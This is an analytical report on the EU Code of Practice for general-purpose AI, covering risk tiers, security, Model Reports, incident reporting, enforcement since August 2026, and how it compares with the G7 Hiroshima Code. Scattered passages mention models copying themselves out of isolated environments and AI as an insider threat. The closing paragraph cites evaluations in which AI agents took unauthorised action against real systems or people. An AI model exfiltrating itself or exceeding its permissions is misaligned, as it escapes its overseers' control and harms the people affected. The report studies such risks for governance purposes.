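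AI Frontiers values the tiers as a form of pre-commitment, because companies must decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, rather than use their discretion around the time of release. A company that has spent a fortune on a model will be tempted to find its risks acceptable, and a written rule makes that harder to do quietly. But the company can also rewrite the rule, since it may update its Framework "as appropriate" if it records what changed and why and gives the AI Office access to the new version. The strength of the pre-commitment therefore depends on whether the AI Office is willing to question changes that suit the company.

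The developer may proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance steps. This rule covers the model's development, the developer's own use of it and its sale.

The timing is less strict for models that stay inside the company. A developer must complete the full assessment and the Model Report before putting a model on the market and after certain later changes. Until the model goes on the market, the developer can rely largely on quick tests, unless their results or an incident make a more thorough evaluation necessary. It could therefore use a powerful model internally for months, for instance to help develop the next one, before having to complete a full assessment.

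### Applying safeguards

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The developer chooses the mitigations, which might include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's answers, training it to refuse some requests, or giving access only to vetted users at first. They must suit the way the developer releases the model. For example, filters on a company's own servers do not affect copies of the model that people download and run elsewhere.

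Commitment 6 is more prescriptive. It requires the developer to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least insiders and an outside group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The developer must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. The fixed minimum does not include foreign intelligence services, though a developer with a leading model would find it hard to argue that none is interested.

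Appendix 4 lists the security measures, which include a register of every device that stores the model's weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff with access, and isolated environments to prevent a model from copying itself outside them. The chapter includes AI models among the possible insider threats. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

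Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The commitment also ends when the developer publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

### The Model Report and its public summary

By the time the model goes on the market, the AI Office must have access to the Model Report. In it, the developer explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what margins it used and what would make that conclusion no longer hold. The report also contains:

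- a description of the model and of how the developer intends it to behave;
- the results of the risk analysis, with and without safeguards;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, and how the testers obtained them;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers;
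- a general description of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

The random samples are a useful safeguard because a summary score can hide a badly designed test, and a company that picked its own examples could choose flattering ones. The AI Office can ask for more if five are not enough.

The developer may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but must first send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The chapter does not require the AI Office's approval before release. A developer can submit its report on launch day, so the AI Office may not see the report before the model is public.

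The developer must update the report when it has good reason to doubt the report's conclusion, for instance after the model gains new tools. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe. If a change to a model requires a new assessment, the developer must complete the assessment and update the report before offering the changed model to customers. Commitment 9 also requires the developer to report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

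The public sees much less than the AI Office, which must handle what it receives under the Act's confidentiality rules. Under Commitment 10, developers publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. A Model Report summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards.

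Developers must publish these summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, although AI Frontiers states without this condition that companies "must publish" them. No summary is needed for a model that qualifies as similarly safe. For other models, a developer could argue that publication is unnecessary, though the AI Office might disagree. Developers must keep more detailed records, such as a full description of the model's architecture, for at least ten years after the model's release, but need to share them with the AI Office only if it asks.

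### What the developer still decides

The developer decides where to set its tiers, how large to make its safety margins, how many scenarios to write and whether to express its estimates in words or numbers. Above all, it decides how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could accept different levels of risk and both follow the chapter, which makes their tiers hard to compare.

This freedom has limits. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company cannot call a measure appropriate merely because it is cheap. The chapter also often requires the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond what developers already accept as best practice. This standard rises as methods improve. The developer must also give the regulator a written justification for its tiers and its decision to proceed, and the regulator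 can ask for the evidence.

Leaving the tiers open is defensible because the science of evaluation is young. Samwald and colleagues call finding the best methods "an evolving challenge", and a fixed test score could be out of date within months. Signatories may also use alternative methods under the chapter if these achieve equal or greater safety more efficiently.

But this argument is stronger for testing methods than for how much risk society should accept. The acceptable level of risk depends on values as well as science, and the people a mistake would harm are mostly not the company's shareholders. The AI Office can criticise the level a company chooses, but the chapter sets no common limit for it to apply.

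In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter called for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and for emergency updates in rare cases. They also warned that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. In September 2026, the Commission's page on the code still offered the July 2025 text.

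### Who has signed, and what signing changes

Following the chapter is a recognised way to show compliance with Article 55. However, the chapter's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find a signatory in breach of the Act. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently.

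The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They include four of the largest technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM) and five well-known model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha). The other twelve are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

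The length of this list is a poor measure of how many companies the chapter applies to, because a company can sign the whole code without having a model with systemic risk. The Commission claims that "most of the relevant providers" have signed and are applying the code. Meta and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, are not on the list.

A developer that does not sign the Code must still meet the four duties in Article 55. The news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes these as duties to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce its risks; document and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The duties also apply to models published under an open licence.

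Non-signatories can choose their own method, which might suit a company that already has a thorough safety process. But they have to persuade the AI Office that the method is adequate, and they cannot rely on a text that the Commission has already accepted. The code is likely to influence that discussion anyway, because officials will have read many Model Reports that follow it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

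The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can begin by asking a provider for documents or other information under Article 91, perhaps after an informal dialogue. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, as the legal site Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

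*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaching the Act, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing a requested measure or denying access for an evaluation.

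The power to fine a company for denying access fills a gap that had embarrassed the Commission earlier in the year, when it could do little except keep talking if a company didn't offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer.

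The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the press had reported on the requests by the 26th.) Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

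Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. All except the question about outside recommendations correspond closely to measures in the Safety and Security chapter. A separate group of more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data.

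The requests followed several security incidents at AI companies that summer. In September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. According to Arab48, a request does not in itself mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen said only that they included some developers of the most advanced models, and that others received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Commission has been easier on signatories than on other providers, which would be the most direct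 evidence of how much signing helps a provider.

The AI Office has since gained other sources of information. Mätzler reported in December that it had opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It may not have enough staff to use all this. In July 2025, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no regulation to enforce but had hired leading experts from AI companies by paying far more than normal government salaries.

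## Did the Hiroshima text shape the EU rules?

The G7 published the Hiroshima Code more than eight months before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal and 20 months before the EU Code, so it could have influenced both. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli writes that the Act "is inspired by" the Hiroshima Code. This is a brief remark in a passage on international cooperation, and she gives no evidence for it.

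The Hiroshima text can't have shaped the Act as a whole, because the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the Hiroshima Process began. It is more likely to have shaped the chapter on general-purpose AI models, which legislators added during the negotiations and were still working on when the Hiroshima Code came out. The best evidence that they used the Hiroshima Code is a single sentence in the Act's preamble.

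### Recital 110 and Action 1

The preamble to an EU law consists of numbered paragraphs called recitals, which explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it but impose no duties. The recital on systemic risk, which appears in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified". The list includes all seven kinds of risk in Action 1 of the Hiroshima Code, in the same order.

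| Risk in Action 1 | Wording in Recital 110 |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Nearly the same, without the reference to non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Nearly the same, without the note that these can be useful for defence |
| Health and safety, including control of physical systems | Nearly the same examples, without the words "health and/or safety" |
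| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Identical |
| Bias, discrimination and breaches of the law | Bias and discrimination only |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights | The same elements in a different order |
| An event that sets off a chain reaction | Identical |

The two texts share mistakes and wording that two groups of drafters working separately would not have produced. Both refer to "an entire domain activity", which presumably should be "domain of activity", and both lack a comma between "design" and "acquisition". The entry on chain reactions matches for all 31 words. The shared topics prove little, since many people writing about AI in 2023 would have mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks.

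The recital also has a mistake of its own, a missing word in "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled". The G7's version, "the ways in which systems can enable" these things, is grammatical. It looks as though someone reworded the G7's phrase in a hurry.

Legislators added one item at the start of the list, on intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This wording closely matches a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration, which national governments and the EU agreed at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. That would explain why the recital refers to international "approaches" in the plural.

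The rest of Recital 110 has no close counterpart in Action 1. The recital starts with broader harms, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and damage to public health or economic security. It then lists factors that affect the level of risk, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it, and whether users can remove its safeguards.

### Where the shared wording came from

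The two texts could also resemble each other because both drew on earlier documents. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the Hiroshima Code as building on existing policies across the G7. These included the White House commitments of July 2023, which EU legislators could have read directly.

Some of the concerns were even older. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* reports that organisations such as the Alignment Research Centre, which had worked with Anthropic, were already testing whether advanced systems act in line with human values.

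But this explanation doesn't cover the whole list, because the White House document has no entry on chain reactions or threats to democratic values. Recital 110 includes both, one of them in the same words as the Hiroshima Code. The recital's drafters must therefore have used the Hiroshima Code, a draft of it, or another text that the G7 also used.

The third possibility is a serious one because the EU took part in both negotiations. According to ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023), the Commission helped develop the G7 texts. It was also involved at the time in the talks between the European Parliament and the member states on the AI Act. The same officials, or at least close colleagues, could have carried wording from one negotiation to the other.

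The G7 text shows signs of European influence. The headings of Actions 1 and 2 refer to a system's "placement on the market". The phrase is unusual in a voluntary code that also covers universities and public bodies, but "placing on the market" is a standard term in EU product law and is used throughout the AI Act. The published texts do not show who suggested the entry on chain reactions, but if it was also an EU official, the legislators were borrowing a European idea back from the G7.

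The European Commission's public account at the time suggests that any influence ran from the EU to the G7 texts. In *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (30 October 2023), it said that the principles and the code would "complement, at international level" the binding rules then being finalised. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described the G7 texts as "reflecting EU values" and the EU as a "regulatory frontrunner". She also called on developers to sign and implement the code as soon as possible.

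The Commission's press release is weak evidence of who influenced whom, since the Commission had an interest in presenting itself as a leader. It is better evidence of how the Commission expected the G7 code and the AI Act to fit together. The code would reach developers outside the EU's jurisdiction and could apply immediately, while the Act would bind companies on the European market. The Commission did not suggest that following the code would satisfy the Act.

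Whoever wrote the list in Recital 110 probably had the Hiroshima Code or a late draft of it at hand. The list matches the G7's in its order and its mistakes, and the legislators credited it to international sources. Caroli's claim is therefore probably right about this list. But the list has limited legal force, and Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk, doesn't include it.

### The instruction to consider international approaches

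Article 56(1) of the EU AI Act gave the Hiroshima Code a second way to influence the EU rules. It requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice. Recital 116 repeats this instruction and adds that codes should help to establish a taxonomy of systemic risks. The EU kept the instruction when it amended Article 56 in 2026.

The instruction is weak. Neither Article 56 nor Recital 116 names the Hiroshima Process or any other international approach, and the drafters of the EU Code only had to take such approaches into account. They could read the Hiroshima Code, disagree with it and still comply.

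The EU Code's drafters made "Alignment with AI Act and International Approaches" one of their principles from the start. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that November, illustrates this principle with standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standards bodies. The second and third drafts keep the same examples. This choice makes sense because the drafters needed methods for testing models, and the Hiroshima Code has almost none.

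The Hiroshima Code appears by name in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, where the drafters explained how they chose the risks that every signatory would have to assess. One consideration was "coverage", meaning that major international frameworks sufficiently recognised the risk. The Hiroshima Code was the first of four examples. The others were an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body and an OECD paper on future AI risks.

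This is the clearest evidence that the Hiroshima Code influenced the EU Code directly, not only through the AI Act. The influence was probably small. Coverage was one of ten considerations, alongside others such as whether the harm would be irreversible and whether a developer could assess the risk. The first draft, five weeks earlier, already had a similar list of risks, though the drafters were still asking for suggestions on how to decide which risks count as systemic. They may have had the Hiroshima Code in mind all along, or used it mainly to justify a list they had already made.

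### From six risks to four

The first draft required signatories to treat six risks as systemic:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control;
- the automated use of models for AI research and development;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

Some of the wording resembles that of earlier texts. The entry on manipulation mentions "risks to democratic values and human rights", and the entry on discrimination refers to "individuals, communities, or societies", as Recital 110 does. In the entry on weapons, the drafters restored the comma between "design" and "acquisition".

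The drafters also sorted the material in a way that neither the G7 nor the legislators had, separating types of risk from the nature of a risk (how it unfolds) and its sources (what gives rise to it). They classed self-replication and the ability to train other models as sources, under "dangerous model capabilities", and chain reactions as an example of how a risk may unfold. They later explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". This improves on the Hiroshima list, which mixes things a model can do with the harm that might result. For example, a model that copies itself inside a sealed laboratory has a worrying ability but has not yet hurt anyone.

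The second draft cut the list to five by moving automated AI research into a broader entry on loss of human oversight. It also narrowed manipulation to large-scale, harmful manipulation. A separate group of "additional risks for consideration" included interference with critical infrastructure, invasions of privacy and sexual images of children. Signatories had to consider these when looking for further systemic risks, but did not have to treat them as systemic.

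The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory risks to the optional list, where privacy already was. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, objected to this change. The drafters argued that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, were better suited to these risks. Under the third draft, a signatory would select an optional risk for further assessment only if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

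CDT made three main arguments against this:

- Recital 110 names bias and privacy among the risks that international approaches have identified, and Article 56 tells the AI Office to take those approaches into account, so the draft was out of step with both.
- The other laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to systems, not models, and the risk assessments in the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
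- Discrimination can be specific to advanced capabilities. CDT cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against it.

The first argument is weaker than it looks because Article 56(1) requires so little. The drafters could also rely on the definition of systemic risk in the Act's articles, which a recital cannot override. But CDT had found a real tension. Legislators had put a broad list of risks from the G7 in the preamble to a law with a narrower definition, so the drafters could not fully follow both.

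The drafters followed the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code's final safety and security chapter lists four specified risks, and neither discrimination nor privacy is among them. Such broader concerns can enter only as possible additional risks, through the procedure for identifying others. Samwald and colleagues name the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced models, rather than the Hiroshima Process, as an example of an outside initiative whose information developers should consider.

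The G7's list thus lost influence as the drafting went on. Its entries on weapons and cyberattacks clearly carried over into two of the four specified risks, and its entry on disinformation partly carried over into a third, harmful manipulation. The fourth, loss of control, has no direct counterpart on the G7's list. It is related to the list's entry on self-replication but closer to the item that legislators added from the Bletchley text.

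### The assessment procedure

The parallels are much weaker on how developers should assess these risks, though one phrase may have carried over. In Action 5, the G7 asks for risk management policies, "including for example accountability and governance processes". Recital 114 of the Act, which the first draft of the Code quotes in a footnote, suggests "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes". This could be another borrowing, but these are stock terms in corporate governance, and the passage has none of the odd wording that makes the match in Recital 110 so convincing.

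The main steps of the EU procedure have no precedent in the Hiroshima Code. The G7 did not ask developers to define levels of risk in advance, add a safety margin, estimate the probability of harm or justify a release to a regulator. The second draft of the EU Code called for developers to align their risk tiers with "best practice and international approaches", but the Hiroshima Code contained no risk tiers.

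The drafters had other material to work from. The second draft tells developers to improve their Frameworks by taking into account "other Frameworks or similar policies that are publicly available", which would include safety policies that companies had already published. The drafters also received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and held workshops with providers. Any of these sources could have contributed more to the procedure than the Hiroshima Code did.

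## Where do the two sets of commitments overlap, and where do they differ?

A developer that has signed the EU Code and also reports under the Hiroshima Process needs to know how much of its work for one covers the other. The table below sets each of the eleven actions in the G7 text beside the closest EU provision. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy by one of the EU Code's drafters, reproduces all three chapters and makes them easier to search together.

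All the verdicts are interpretations of the two texts, not an official mapping, and lawyers could reasonably dispute some of them. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) includes a partial comparison, but it covers only transparency and predates the EU Code. The commitments in the table are from the Safety and Security chapter unless another chapter is named.

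| Hiroshima action | Nearest EU provision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks | Commitments 1 to 5 | Same subject, more specific in the EU |
| 2. Monitor systems after release | Commitments 3 and 9 | Same subject, more specific in the EU |
| 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limits | Commitment 10; Transparency chapter; AI Act Article 53 | Same subject, more specific in the EU, but mostly confidential |
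| 4. Share information and report incidents | Commitments 7 and 9; Transparency chapter | Same subject, more specific in the EU for regulators and business customers; no EU Code counterpart for sharing with other developers |
| 5. Adopt risk management and governance policies | Commitments 1 and 8 | Same subject, more specific in the EU |
| 6. Invest in security | Commitment 6 | Same subject, more specific in the EU |
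| 7. Help people recognise AI-generated content | AI Act Article 50 | No EU Code counterpart |
| 8. Prioritise research on reducing risks | None, though a recital encourages innovation in safety | No EU Code counterpart |
| 9. Build AI for global challenges | None | No EU Code counterpart |
| 10. Contribute to technical standards | Copyright chapter | Same duty, but only for standards on copyright signals |
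| 11. Manage data and protect privacy and intellectual property | Copyright chapter | Same subject, more specific in the EU on copyright; no separate EU Code duty on data quality or privacy |

Seven of the Hiroshima Code's actions have a full or partial EU counterpart that is more detailed. A company that has followed the EU Code can therefore describe much of that work in a Hiroshima report, but one that has followed only the Hiroshima Code would still have to do most of the work for the EU Code.

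The two sets of commitments overlap less for general-purpose AI models without systemic risk, because the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter doesn't cover them. For these models, the Code has no counterpart to G7 Actions 1, 2, 5 and 6. The G7 still expects their developers to test for risks and protect model weights if their products count as advanced AI systems.

### Risk assessment and governance

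Under both codes, developers should assess and reduce risks from early development until after release, but a company that completes the EU assessment may not have covered everything in Action 1 of the G7 code.

The two sets of commitments differ in the risks they cover. The G7's list includes discrimination and privacy, but a signatory of the EU chapter can drop them if they do not meet the legal definition of systemic risk. It would then have little to report on them under the G7's Action 1.

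The two sets of commitments also differ in scope. The EU chapter's preamble limits it to models, although developers should also consider the software and computing power that people are likely to use with them, while the G7 addresses the whole system. Under the EU chapter, a company might test how its model answers questions about nerve agents. Under the G7's Action 1, it should also consider whether the chatbot built on that model could reveal one user's conversation to another.

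The EU duty is also legally binding, which is rare. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that have no leading AI developer, counting the EU among them. In their July 2026 data, only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

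On governance, Action 5 and Commitment 8 both call for clear responsibilities within the company. The G7 gives no further detail, while the EU chapter separates four roles: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring how well others manage them, and giving the board assurance that the arrangements work. An internal audit team could fill the last role. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements, such as making one board member responsible for oversight.

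Action 5 goes further than the EU chapter on two points. First, developers should publish their governance policies, while the EU chapter requires a public summary of the Framework only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Second, the G7 calls for policies and training that familiarise staff with their duties. The EU chapter requires training on insider threats, but otherwise treats staff awareness (measured, for example, by an anonymous survey) as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture.

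### Security of model weights

Security is probably the closest match among the seven. Under both codes, developers should limit access to unreleased weights, fix vulnerabilities and guard against insider threats. The EU chapter adds technical detail, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security and a check at least every six months on who and what can access the weights. Developers must also explain in the Model Report how far their measures align with international standards or other guidance, such as a RAND report on securing model weights.

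The security benchmark in Action 6 is how a company protects its own trade secrets, while the EU chapter describes the attackers a company must be able to keep out.

The Hiroshima text is wider in scope. It mentions algorithms, servers and datasets as well as weights, and it has no equivalent of the EU exemption for models less capable than one already available for download. A company with an ageing private model might therefore not have to give it special protection under the EU's Commitment 6, but Hiroshima's Action 6 would still apply.

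### Public reports and confidential documents

Action 3 of the G7 code of conduct mainly covers what developers tell the public. The EU Code requires far more documentation, but most of it goes to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model.

The Transparency chapter has three measures:

- Providers document each model by the time they release it, keep the documentation up to date and retain old versions for ten years after release. They can use a standard form.
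- They publish contact details for requests. They give companies that build on the model the information meant for them, and normally answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days.
- They check the documentation for accuracy and protect it against unintended changes.

The form shows who may see each item. The AI Office receives the items meant for it only if it asks, and it must give the legal basis and purpose of its request. The chapter encourages providers to consider publishing some of the information, but does not require publication.

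Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider to publish a summary of the content used to train its model. The Commission adopted a template for this summary in July 2025, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025) by the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. The Hiroshima Code only lists transparency as one of the measures developers could take on data. The EU rules therefore entitle the public to learn more about training data, but the G7 sets higher expectations for publishing evaluation results.

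Bommasani and colleagues tried to measure such differences in early 2024. They counted how many of 100 indicators from an index that scores AI developers on openness matched a requirement in each of six government policies. Twelve matched a requirement in the G7 code, and 30 matched one in the AI Act.

| Subject of the requirement | G7 code | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power | 0 | 9 |
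| The model itself, including its capabilities and risks | 7 | 13 |
| Distribution, use and impact | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 30 |

Much of the gap came from the first row. Some of the Act's requirements, such as disclosing energy use and development time, appeared in none of the other five policies.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers assessed each policy as it stood on 1 February 2024, when the AI Act was not yet in force and the EU Code was 17 months away, so they did not count later items such as Model Reports. They also gave each item equal weight, whoever received it. They classed the G7's 12 requirements as disclosure to the public, while the Act's 30 were divided among the public, other companies and government. The public would therefore not necessarily learn more from the Act's requirements than from the G7's.

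The paper's broader criticism remains more relevant. Bommasani and colleagues found that all six policies lacked precision, for instance on how to report evaluation results, and proposed a standard public report for all developers. Bommasani later became vice-chair of the group that wrote the Transparency chapter. The chapter's form standardises what providers record, but not what they publish.

### Copyright, standards and labels

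The G7 encourages developers to have "appropriate safeguards" for intellectual property. The Copyright chapter turns this general aim into five measures for providers:

- adopt a copyright policy, set it out in a single document and make someone responsible for it;
- when collecting data from the web, respect paywalls and avoid sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, large-scale infringers;
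- follow machine-readable instructions from rightsholders who do not want their work used, including those in a site's robots.txt file;
- take proportionate steps to prevent the model from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses in the terms of service;
- give rightsholders a contact point and deal with their complaints within a reasonable time.

A company that follows all five measures in the Code's copyright chapter can show that it has the copyright policy required by Article 53 of the AI Act. It could still lose a copyright case, because following the chapter does not by itself mean that the company complies with copyright law.

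The third measure of the Copyright chapter also contains the only close match for the G7's Action 10, which encourages developers to contribute to technical standards. The measure encourages signatories to help develop standards for the signals that rightsholders use. Action 10 covers many more subjects, including watermarking, cybersecurity and testing methods.

The EU Code does not include labels for AI-generated content because legislators put them in a different part of the AI Act. Under Article 50, users of certain AI systems must be told when they are dealing with AI and when AI has generated or altered content. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* summarises this duty, which applies to AI systems, while the EU Code covers models.

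The Safety and Security chapter mentions watermarks as an optional way for a developer to track how people use its model after release. Action 7 has a different purpose, which is to help people recognise AI-generated content. A company reporting on Action 7 should therefore draw on its work on Article 50, not its work on the EU Code.

### EU duties with no Hiroshima counterpart

Some of the most demanding parts of the EU Code match nothing in the G7 text. Signatories with a systemic-risk model must:

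- set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and hold the model back if it does not meet them;
- give the AI Office their Framework and a Model Report;
- estimate when their models will reach a higher risk tier;
- give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model after release;
- keep records for fixed periods, such as five years for incidents.

The decision on acceptable risk is the most important of these. The Hiroshima Code has no rule for when a risk is too high, so a developer can complete every test in Action 1 without deciding what result would stop the release.

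The G7 could have included risk thresholds in a voluntary text. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of voluntary promises by leading developers, companies set such thresholds and explain what they will do if a model exceeds them. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes these promises as covering all the leading developers at the time. The G7 therefore chose to leave thresholds out of the Hiroshima Code, or at least its seven governments could not agree on more in 2023.

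Notification is different because it requires a recipient. Pistillo and Stix, who work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the main voluntary frameworks, including the Hiroshima Code. They found that all of the frameworks called for developers to share information about dangerous capabilities, but none required this before release. A government could therefore learn about a dangerous capability at the same time as everyone else.

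Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will, which can happen while the model is still in training. Under the EU Code, the AI Office then receives the Framework before release, but it may not receive the Model Report until launch day. Pistillo and Stix wrote before the EU Code existed, and the Code has filled only part of the gap they identified.

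### Reporting a serious incident

The heading of Action 4 calls on developers to "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents. The explanation below it lists other kinds of information to share but does not mention incidents. Like Action 2, Action 4 contains no definition, deadline or named recipient.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Commitment 9 makes this specific by setting deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

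| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

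These deadlines depend on the type of harm, although the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes them as depending on severity. Companies have more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack can spread while the authorities wait. Companies may miss a deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

The first report covers what happened and when, who suffered harm, which model was involved and how, what the company is doing about it, and what it recommends the authorities do. The company can leave gaps if it notes them. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company sends a final report with a root cause analysis. National authorities also receive the reports where applicable.

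Companies must also look for incidents by checking sources such as police reports, news stories and social media, and by making it easier for users and business customers to report problems.

The Commission published a form for serious incident reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but questions whether the principle will hold in practice.

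It is less clear what counts as serious. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, summarises the Act's definition as covering four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list does not include cybersecurity breaches, although the EU Code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting them. The EU Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a company could argue that it has to report a cyberattack only if the attack also leads to one of the four outcomes. The better reading is that signatories should report serious cyberattacks in any case, since otherwise the separate deadline would have little purpose. But this remains uncertain, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* gives the criteria for reporting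 serious incidents as an example of what the EU Code leaves unanswered.

Near misses are another weak point. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the AI Act with a Californian law on advanced AI, which found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. The EU Code helps a little by requiring a company to include any connected pattern of near misses when it reports a serious incident. A near miss can also oblige the company to update its Model Report, but it does not trigger an incident report on its own.

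This matters for testing, where developers may catch dangerous behaviour before it does serious harm. Schwab and colleagues note that, in ten evaluation runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

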